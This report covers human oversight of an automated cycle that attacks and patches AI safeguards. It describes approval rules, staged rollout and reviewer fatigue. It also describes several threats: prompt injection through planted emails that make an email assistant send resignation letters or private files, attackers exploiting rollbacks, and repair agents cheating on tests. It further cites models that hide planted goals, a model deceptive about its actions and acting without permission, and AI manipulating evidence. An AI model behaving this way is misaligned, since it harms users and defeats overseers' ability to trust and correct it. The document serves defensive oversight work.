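Small rises in false refusals add up across patches, so the authorisation should cap the total rise, measured against a fixed old version, as well as the rise from each patch. It should also cap the number of temporary filters that can run at once. Finally, it should limit how often the agent may submit a candidate, because with enough attempts a useless patch will eventually pass by luck.

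With those additions, advance authorisation seems to work well for temporary, reversible tightening, but it works poorly for retraining because nobody can describe beforehand what else the new weights will change.

### Separate people for separate steps

Approval only helps if the approver is independent of whoever made the change. Accountants call this separation of duties. For example, an employee who requests a payment can't also authorise it. In the cycle, the repair agent writes the patch, a test system it cannot edit produces the results, a person approves the patch, and a release system installs only the exact version they approved. That last step is necessary because, as the Grok incident showed, someone with access to the live prompt can otherwise bypass the reviewers.

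Having a second model approve changes adds little independence if both models use the same account or read the same misleading report. The approver should take the figures from the test system and treat the repair agent's explanation as a claim to check. For the more extreme case in which AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that analysts across the industry consider the possibility that the systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

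A company may want more than one person to approve access to its most valuable files. Anthropic (2026) still lists plans from October 2024 to require authorisation from several people for access to model weights, and code review for production software. The company described those plans as non-binding.

The record should also name one approver and a deputy. If "the safety team" approved a patch, each member may have assumed that someone else read the results. A named approver can later explain the decision and what would change it. The approver needs the power to reject a change without first persuading the people whose launch depends on its approval.

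Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs security flaws in code, shows how this division can work for software. It looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and runs automatic checks, including one that confirms the program still does what it did before. When Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender in October 2025, the company's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to the project that owned the code. The project's maintainers then decided whether to accept it, so each patch needed approval from two groups with different interests.

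CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in about six months, fewer than three a week, which is slow enough for people to review each patch carefully. Careful review would be much harder at the pace of Chen and colleagues' agents, although a reviewer would need to read only their winning methods.

### Release in stages, and the way back

An approved patch can still fail with real users, so developers usually release it to 1 per cent of them first, then perhaps 10 per cent, and compare each group with users who still have the old version.

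When the first stage of a release is small, it needs time to reveal a problem. At 100,000 requests a day, 1 per cent of users send about 42 an hour. If the patch raises the refusal rate from 1 to 5 per cent, the developer would expect about two refusals in the first hour instead of 0.4, and a difference that small could easily be chance. After a day, the developer would expect about 50 refusals instead of 10, which makes the problem obvious.

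Staged release is much worse at finding missed attacks. If the whole product receives ten attacks a day, the 1 per cent group receives one every ten days on average. Several days without incident provide almost no evidence about whether the patch introduced a vulnerability, so the attack tests have to come before release.

An automatic rollback restores the old version without waiting for a person. The developer might set it to trigger when the new version has refused at least 20 requests and its refusal rate is at least twice that of the comparison group. That would take about ten hours in the example, and much less for a very bad patch.

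The old version has to be ready to run. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT‑4o. Stopping a model is faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now halt a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. A product may need both a quick stop for the dangerous function and a slower return to the old version.

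Attackers can also exploit a rollback. If they know that a rise in refusals removes a new filter, they can send thousands of harmless messages written to trigger the filter, then attack once it is gone. During a live attack, the system should therefore fall back not on the unprotected version but on something stricter and simpler, such as requiring a click before each message is sent.

### An attack at two in the morning

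Here is how these rules might work in one invented case. The developer has authorised temporary holds on incoming mail in advance.

| Time | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | Planted emails start to arrive, about 200 an hour, and one in ten produces a letter of resignation | Attacker |
| 2.10 | Three letters have gone out that no user requested; an alert wakes the on-call engineer | Monitoring |
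| 2.15 | A new filter is ready to hold emails that resemble the planted ones | Repair agent |
| 2.25 | The filter holds 46 of 50 reworded attacks and 2 of 1,000 recent legitimate emails, within the limits | Test system |
| 2.30 | The filter goes live for all users, for 12 hours | Release system |
| 2.35 | The engineer reads the logs, confirms the attack and leaves the filter on | On-call engineer |
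| 9.00 | The approver decides what happens next | Named safety engineer |

The alert depends on a record that the letters were sent, rather than on the judge's opinion of suspicious text. When attacks are rare, most of a judge's alarms can be false, and an outsider could deliberately trigger false alarms to make the assistant block a competitor's mail. The authorisation should therefore forbid filters that match the name of a person or company.

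The release system skips the 1 per cent stage because it would leave 99 per cent of users exposed. Skipping it is acceptable for a filter that only delays mail. About ten letters had gone out by 2.30, and without the filter another 130 would have gone out by 9.00. If the real attacks resemble the reworded ones, the filter lets through about ten of those 130.

If the engineer hadn't answered by 2.40, the system would have required a click before sending each letter. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving severe alerts works in a similar way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of a concern. The two targets together could allow up to an hour before anything stops. In this case about 20 letters would go out in that time, which is a good reason to apply the temporary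 filter first.

In the morning, the approver finds that the filter has held 1,250 emails. Five in a random sample of 100 are legitimate, so the filter is probably holding about 60 legitimate emails that someone has to release. The approver can extend the filter, replace it or let it lapse. The repair agent has also proposed a permanent rule that requires a click whenever an incoming email prompts the assistant to write to someone else. That rule goes through the full test sheet because the emergency has passed.

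If nobody decides, the filter expires at 2.30 that afternoon and the vulnerability returns. It is better for the system to require a click before every send once the filter expires. Users will find that annoying, and their complaints should soon lead someone to decide.

### Who decides at the largest developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks for their most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One letter of resignation is far below that level, but the frameworks are still the best public evidence of who makes the final decision at each company.

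Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level of capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Those rules date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the wording doesn't require either body to be involved.

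OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, which had been due for release in October. According to an interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without the user's permission. The comparison with the previous version was essential, as it is on the test sheet for the email assistant.

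Anthropic's experts write a risk report every three to six months. Its policy names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, as the people who judge whether the report is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models. Requiring a second approval here is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find this argument tempting.

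The board must also approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust. The policy has changed substantially. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows release only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, but does not name that body. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), an earlier version gave examples of the councils involved. In an update on its AI work, Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The commentator frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's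 governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

Google also requires a new capability assessment for a later version of a model if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs much better, and if these changes could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk. A patch that only loosened a filter would not trigger this assessment, because it would not make the model more capable. Reviewers might still see the patch, since Google requires review of any material update to a model's safety case.

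All three arrangements are too slow to control a cycle that adopts patches every night. At Anthropic, a changed safeguard might first appear in a risk report months later, if it was noteworthy enough to include. A developer also needs a lower-level process, something like the approval table, and a rule for when a patch is serious enough to escalate to the people these frameworks name.

### Safety cases before training continues

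*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. For the email assistant, the test sheet might show that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 6 of 100 scenarios. A safety case would also have to include the reasons that attacker was strong enough and six successes are acceptable, along with the assumptions that would make the argument fail if they were false.

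On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Several senior people, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the leaders in charge of a run would also be accountable for its safety case and any incident, and that this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

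Giving several reviewers a veto is better than requiring one signature, but only if the reviewers look at different things. Three executives who read the same summary will tend to miss the same fault. Holding research leaders accountable for incidents may help more, because it gives the people who most want the run to continue a reason to be cautious.

Two of the other proposals would be useful in any attack-and-repair cycle. OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model produced, such as training data or scores. If the judge for the email assistant proved faulty, the developer could find every patch that depended on its verdicts. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

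The same article notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's release or its use inside the company. They would apply to a cycle that retrains a frontier target model by self-play, but not to one that edits filters. thezvi is unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but considers it far ahead of current practice.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. In early December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would require a company to show adequate safeguards before its models passed a set limit on capability. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. For now, the company that wants to continue training also decides whether its own safety case is good enough.

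### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act does not require a person to approve every patch, but two of its articles are relevant to the cycle. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's security. These duties have applied since August 2025. A well-documented cycle would supply some of the required records, although a log of planted emails provides little evidence about risks from weapons or large cyberattacks. A company that only rents a model for its email assistant would normally leave these duties to the model's provider.

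OpenAI says it will update its report on a model covered by the EU Act if further training materially changes the model's capabilities and so undermines the grounds for accepting its risks. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, while OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. People must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. As of December 2026, the EU had postponed this duty to December 2027, and to a later date for AI built into certain regulated products.

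Even then, Article 14 will not cover most email assistants. It could cover one that ranks job applications as they arrive. Article 14 requires oversight of the system in use, so the employer's staff would need to be able to reject a ranking or stop the assistant. But a repair agent could change the filter overnight without breaking Article 14, as long as staff could still oversee the assistant. If the change were a substantial modification that the provider had not planned for, Article 43(4) would require a new assessment.

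## Making human review work at the cycle's pace

The approval rules only work if the assigned reviewers have time to read what they approve. Suppose the cycle for the email assistant produces 200 patches a week that pass their automatic tests, and a careful review takes 45 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 150 hours a week. If each reviewer can give 20 hours a week, the developer needs eight reviewers.

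Grouping similar patches, sorting them by risk and sampling the least risky ones can save more than half of that time. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Patches in one week | Number | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen a safeguard, change the weights or change the judge | 20 | Two people each read every patch in full | 30 |
| Permanently tighten a filter or rule | 60, in 15 groups | One person spends an hour on each group | 15 |
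| Temporary holds that a person authorised in advance | 120 | The on-call engineer spends 5 minutes on each, and someone reads a random 12 in full | 19 |
| Total | 200 | | 64 |

Four reviewers can manage 64 hours of review, but each shortcut can miss something. A reviewer who reads the shared explanation for a group of four patches may overlook that one of them also exempts a sender from the filter. Sorting fails if a patch that loosens a safeguard ends up in a lower row. The test system should therefore assign each patch's row based on the files it changes and the results of the replayed attacks, not on the repair agent's description.

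### What a random sample finds

If 2.4 per cent of patches are bad, a random audit of 100 has a good chance of including at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.024)^100 ≈ 91%

In the experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) were flagged for cheating. An audit of 100 of those methods, chosen at random, would include only 2.4 of the 39 on average, leaving 36 or 37 unread. An audit of this size can therefore show that the cycle has a problem, but it would catch very few of the bad patches and give only a rough estimate of their number. If reviewers find two bad patches in 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent, or from 4 to 113 bad patches among 1,601.

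The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad patch they read. If they recognise half, the chance of finding at least one falls to 70 per cent.

Reviewers can get more from a sample by following up on what they find. For example, 26 of the 39 flags were for resubmitting an unchanged method. A reviewer who notices one such resubmission can have a simple program search all 1,601 records for others.

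Reviewers can also find more bad patches by reading more of the suspicious ones. Suppose a model marks 160 of the 1,601 patches as suspicious, and these include 26 of the 39 bad ones. Reviewers who read 50 marked and 50 unmarked patches would find 8.6 bad ones on average, compared with 2.4 in 100 patches chosen at random. The 50 unmarked patches would contain less than half a bad patch on average, but reviewers need to read them to learn what the model misses.

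### How carefully people review

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid too much. People may miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, or follow the aid's advice when that advice is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it. The studies are older than language models, but a reviewer who sees a page of passed tests is in a similar position. A reminder to be careful probably won't help much, and a second approver who reads the same page may help less than the developer expects.

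Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask (Green, 2021). Such policies can create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility while front-line staff take the blame.

More recent evidence comes from coding agents, many of which ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of these requests, according to an Anthropic figure discussed in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a later figure of 97 per cent in August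 2026.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the system replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

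An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed. Adding a tester as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their own projects. But patch reviewers may not feel much personal risk either.

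The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but the contrast suggests that people think harder about one substantial decision than about a long series of small ones. Turning patch review into a series of quick approvals would be a mistake.

### A company that doubled its output

Code review shows what can happen when work grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026; a different group from PIPETTE's) is a study of one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave the company a year to double, using AI tools, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. The company came close after ten months.

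| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, early 2025 = 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, early 2025 = 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated review | 19% | 84% |

People carefully reviewed more pull requests than before. If the percentages are applied to the growth in volume, about two-thirds more pull requests received a written comment, but about nine times as many received no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

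The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests that it was right to leave some reviewing to software. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and incidents. It would be even weaker for safeguards, since a hole in a filter may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it.

The company's target counted completed pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not the decline in review. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. An attack-and-repair cycle needs the same targets, because otherwise the number of patches adopted would look like progress.

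The polish of AI-written work may make the problem worse. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects practitioners' comments, including the view that reviewers approve professional-looking code faster because they examine it less. These comments are opinions, not measurements, but the same could happen with a repair agent's bad patches, because the agent writes fluent explanations for those too.

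### Agents that do the first reading

Agents can take over some of the reading. In July 2025, Anthropic described three agents it had built to help people examine models before release. One held hundreds of conversations in parallel with a test model, looking for any worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 behaviours researchers had planted, but its search was so broad that people still had to read many transcripts.

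Another agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to keep a goal secret. It identified the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it held on to its first idea for too long. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

Later tests used more models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it was trained not to admit. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped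 much less with models that had learned it from example conversations.

More evidence did not always help the agent. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of conversations from the auditing tool Petri, its overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent, though it became much better at finding one behaviour, excessive deference to users. Sometimes the agent didn't use a tool enough, or couldn't tell useful evidence from noise. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. Even after a successful run, a person could still have nine wrong guesses to check.

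Researchers have also tried to make these audits more realistic. Mistakes in the scenarios that Petri generates can reveal to the target model that it is being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore starts from real coding sessions, and Anthropic did something similar with internal sessions when it audited Claude Mythos 5. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the findings can also depend on what the auditing model knows beforehand.

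For the email assistant, an auditing agent could follow the same instructions in conversations with the old and patched versions, then send a reviewer the ones in which the two behave differently. The reviewer might then read 30 conversations instead of 3,000. Someone should still read a few that the agent didn't send, because it will miss some problems.

### What the approver reads

For each patch that needs a full review, the approver should receive a short decision packet. The example below uses invented results and covers the revised attachment rule, which asks the user to confirm the recipient instead of blocking the document.

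| Part of the packet | Entry for the revised attachment rule |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve, reject or send back by Thursday noon. Without a decision, the current version stays. |
| Attack class | An email poses as an item on the user's to-do list, and the assistant sends a private document to a stranger. |
| Change in plain words | If the address came from an incoming email, the assistant shows the user the address and the file name, and waits for a click before sending. |
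| Attacks | Of 300 variants, 84 worked without the rule and 4 with it. An adaptive attacker broke 92 of 100 scenarios without the rule and 8 with it. |
| Legitimate work | Of 500 genuine requests that resemble the attack, the assistant refused 6 without the rule and 7 with it. About 1 request in 100 now needs an extra click. |
| Main assumption | 19 out of 20 users read the address before they click. |
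| Not tested | Links to shared files, languages other than English, use on a phone |
| How to undo it | Switch off the rule, which takes five minutes. Nobody can recall a document that has already gone out. |
| Examples | Logs of two successful attacks and two ordinary requests, which the test system picked at random |

The promising attack results depend on the assumption about users. If real users were no more careful than Anthropic's testers, about 86 per cent would click without noticing the problem, around 73 of the 300 variants would work, and the rule would stop only 11 of the 84 attacks. Users might do better here, since the assistant would ask them rarely and in plain words, but nobody has tested that. A good approver would send the patch back for a trial with real people. The head of testing would also have to approve a different limit before the patch could pass, because the original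 allowed no successful variants.

Without the line about the main assumption, the approver would have had little reason to question the results. The line on what remains untested also gives the approver a reason to question them, because a list of passed tests doesn't show what is missing.

Research on coding agents supports describing a change by its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in current products are a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?*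 (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the user can recover from an action.

The test system should supply the figures and choose the logs. The repair agent can draft the plain description, but the approver should compare it with the changed lines and the agent's frozen write-up.

### Testing the reviewers

A developer can measure how well people review by planting bad patches. Someone outside the review team prepares a patch with a known fault and a convincing packet, and puts it in the queue. The release system blocks the patch's identifier, so the patch can't reach users even if a reviewer approves it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls a similar exercise habituation testing.

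Faults from earlier rounds of the cycle make good material for planted patches. A planted patch might, for example, remove a log while tidying the code, or block all mail from law firms. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted patches, their catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 88 per cent. At four planted patches a week, the developer has this estimate after five weeks, and each patch takes 45 minutes to read.

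The catch rate also gives a rough idea of how many real faults get through. Suppose reviewers find seven bad patches among those they read in a quarter:

bad patches read ≈ bad patches found ÷ catch rate = 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10

About three of the ten were therefore approved by mistake. This estimate is sound only if the planted faults are as hard to notice as the real ones. If they are easier to notice, the true number is higher.

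A reviewer who rejected every patch would have a perfect catch rate, so the developer also has to track how often reviewers reject good patches. Reviewers should know that some patches are planted, but not which ones. The developer should use the results to improve the packets and adjust the workload, because reviewers who expect punishment for a miss will start to reject anything unusual.

Between these tests, ordinary records can show when review is becoming a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends tracking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of reviews. A reviewer who approves a packet with four logs in 40 seconds probably hasn't read them. That report also points out that when approval becomes a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy specifies.

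Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before they adopt it. The public would then review and approve that justification. A company could gather similar evidence about its own cycle by running planted patches through the review process before letting the cycle change anything.

### Time, refusal and harmful material

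People become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention, according to Parasuraman and Manzey. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they sometimes skipped review when short of time. Reviewers therefore need hours with no other duties and a daily limit on packets. Four 45-minute packets take three hours. If more patches arrive than the reviewers can read, the cycle should slow down so that reviews don't get shorter.

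The reviewer who signs off on a patch needs the power to reject it, and also to pause new proposals when the packets are poor or the queue is too long. Managers shouldn't judge reviewers by how many patches they approve. It also helps if no patch is released by default when a reviewer is unsure. In the packet above, the current version stays in place if the reviewer makes no decision.

Some reviewers have to read disturbing material. Planted emails are mostly dull, but successful jailbreaks can contain detailed violence, abuse or encouragement of self-harm. Reviewers should see a short description first and open the full text only if the decision depends on it. They should be able to decline a subject without giving a reason, rotate to other work and talk to a counsellor during working hours. Contractors need the same protection as employees. Removing duplicates before review also helps,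 because reviewers then don't have to read the same harmful answer repeatedly.

### Whether human review can scale

Some security executives think people will have to leave the loop. At a conference in March 2026, Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said that human involvement in many defence processes is too slow during an attack by AI agents. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said human involvement was not a long-term solution for operations at scale. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports both views and adds that PayPal already responds without people in some high-confidence cases. In August, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported similar doubts as companies prepare to deploy thousands of agents.

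Temporary holds authorised in advance largely address DeSouza's objection about speed. Smith's objection about volume is harder to answer. Nobody can read 200 patches a week carefully, and the evidence on permission requests suggests that making people try would produce approvals that mean very little.

One proposal is that people review rules, exceptions and samples instead of every patch. Half an hour spent reviewing a filter's policy can do more good than half an hour on one of the many training examples that the policy shapes. But rules can't cover every situation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that permissions set in advance may not fit later situations, and that automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions.

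Review by exception depends on the right cases reaching a person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates approval fatigue and finds that reducing the number of requests improves security only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The simulation's fatigue levels are assumptions, but the conclusion seems hard to avoid. If the sorting step misclassifies a loosened safeguard as a routine change, even a well-rested reviewer will never see it.

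Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggests a way to decide when people can leave decisions to an AI. A company logs its AI's decisions, has people check whether they would have decided the same way, and calculates how often they agree. As agreement approaches 100 per cent, people become confident enough to let the AI decide. For patches, this score would be as misleading as overall agreement is for a judge of rare attacks, because a model that approved every patch could score nearly 98 per cent. The developer should measure the share of bad patches that the model catches, using the same planted patches that test the human reviewers.

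An automatic reviewer may well do better on that test. Anthropic's classifier did far better than its testers, and it improved further after Apollo Research, an outside company, attacked it. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo then tried others that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Loosening a safeguard for every user of an email assistant seems to be such a change.

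The critics are right that people can't read every patch at the cycle's pace, but that doesn't justify letting the cycle change its safeguards without human involvement. Automatic reviewers can handle the routine patches, as long as people keep testing those reviewers. People can then review the policy, the changes that loosen protection and a sample of the rest. If the developer can't find four reviewers for the 64 hours in the example, it can run a slower cycle. Two reviewers have 40 hours a week between them, enough for about 125 patches of the same mix.
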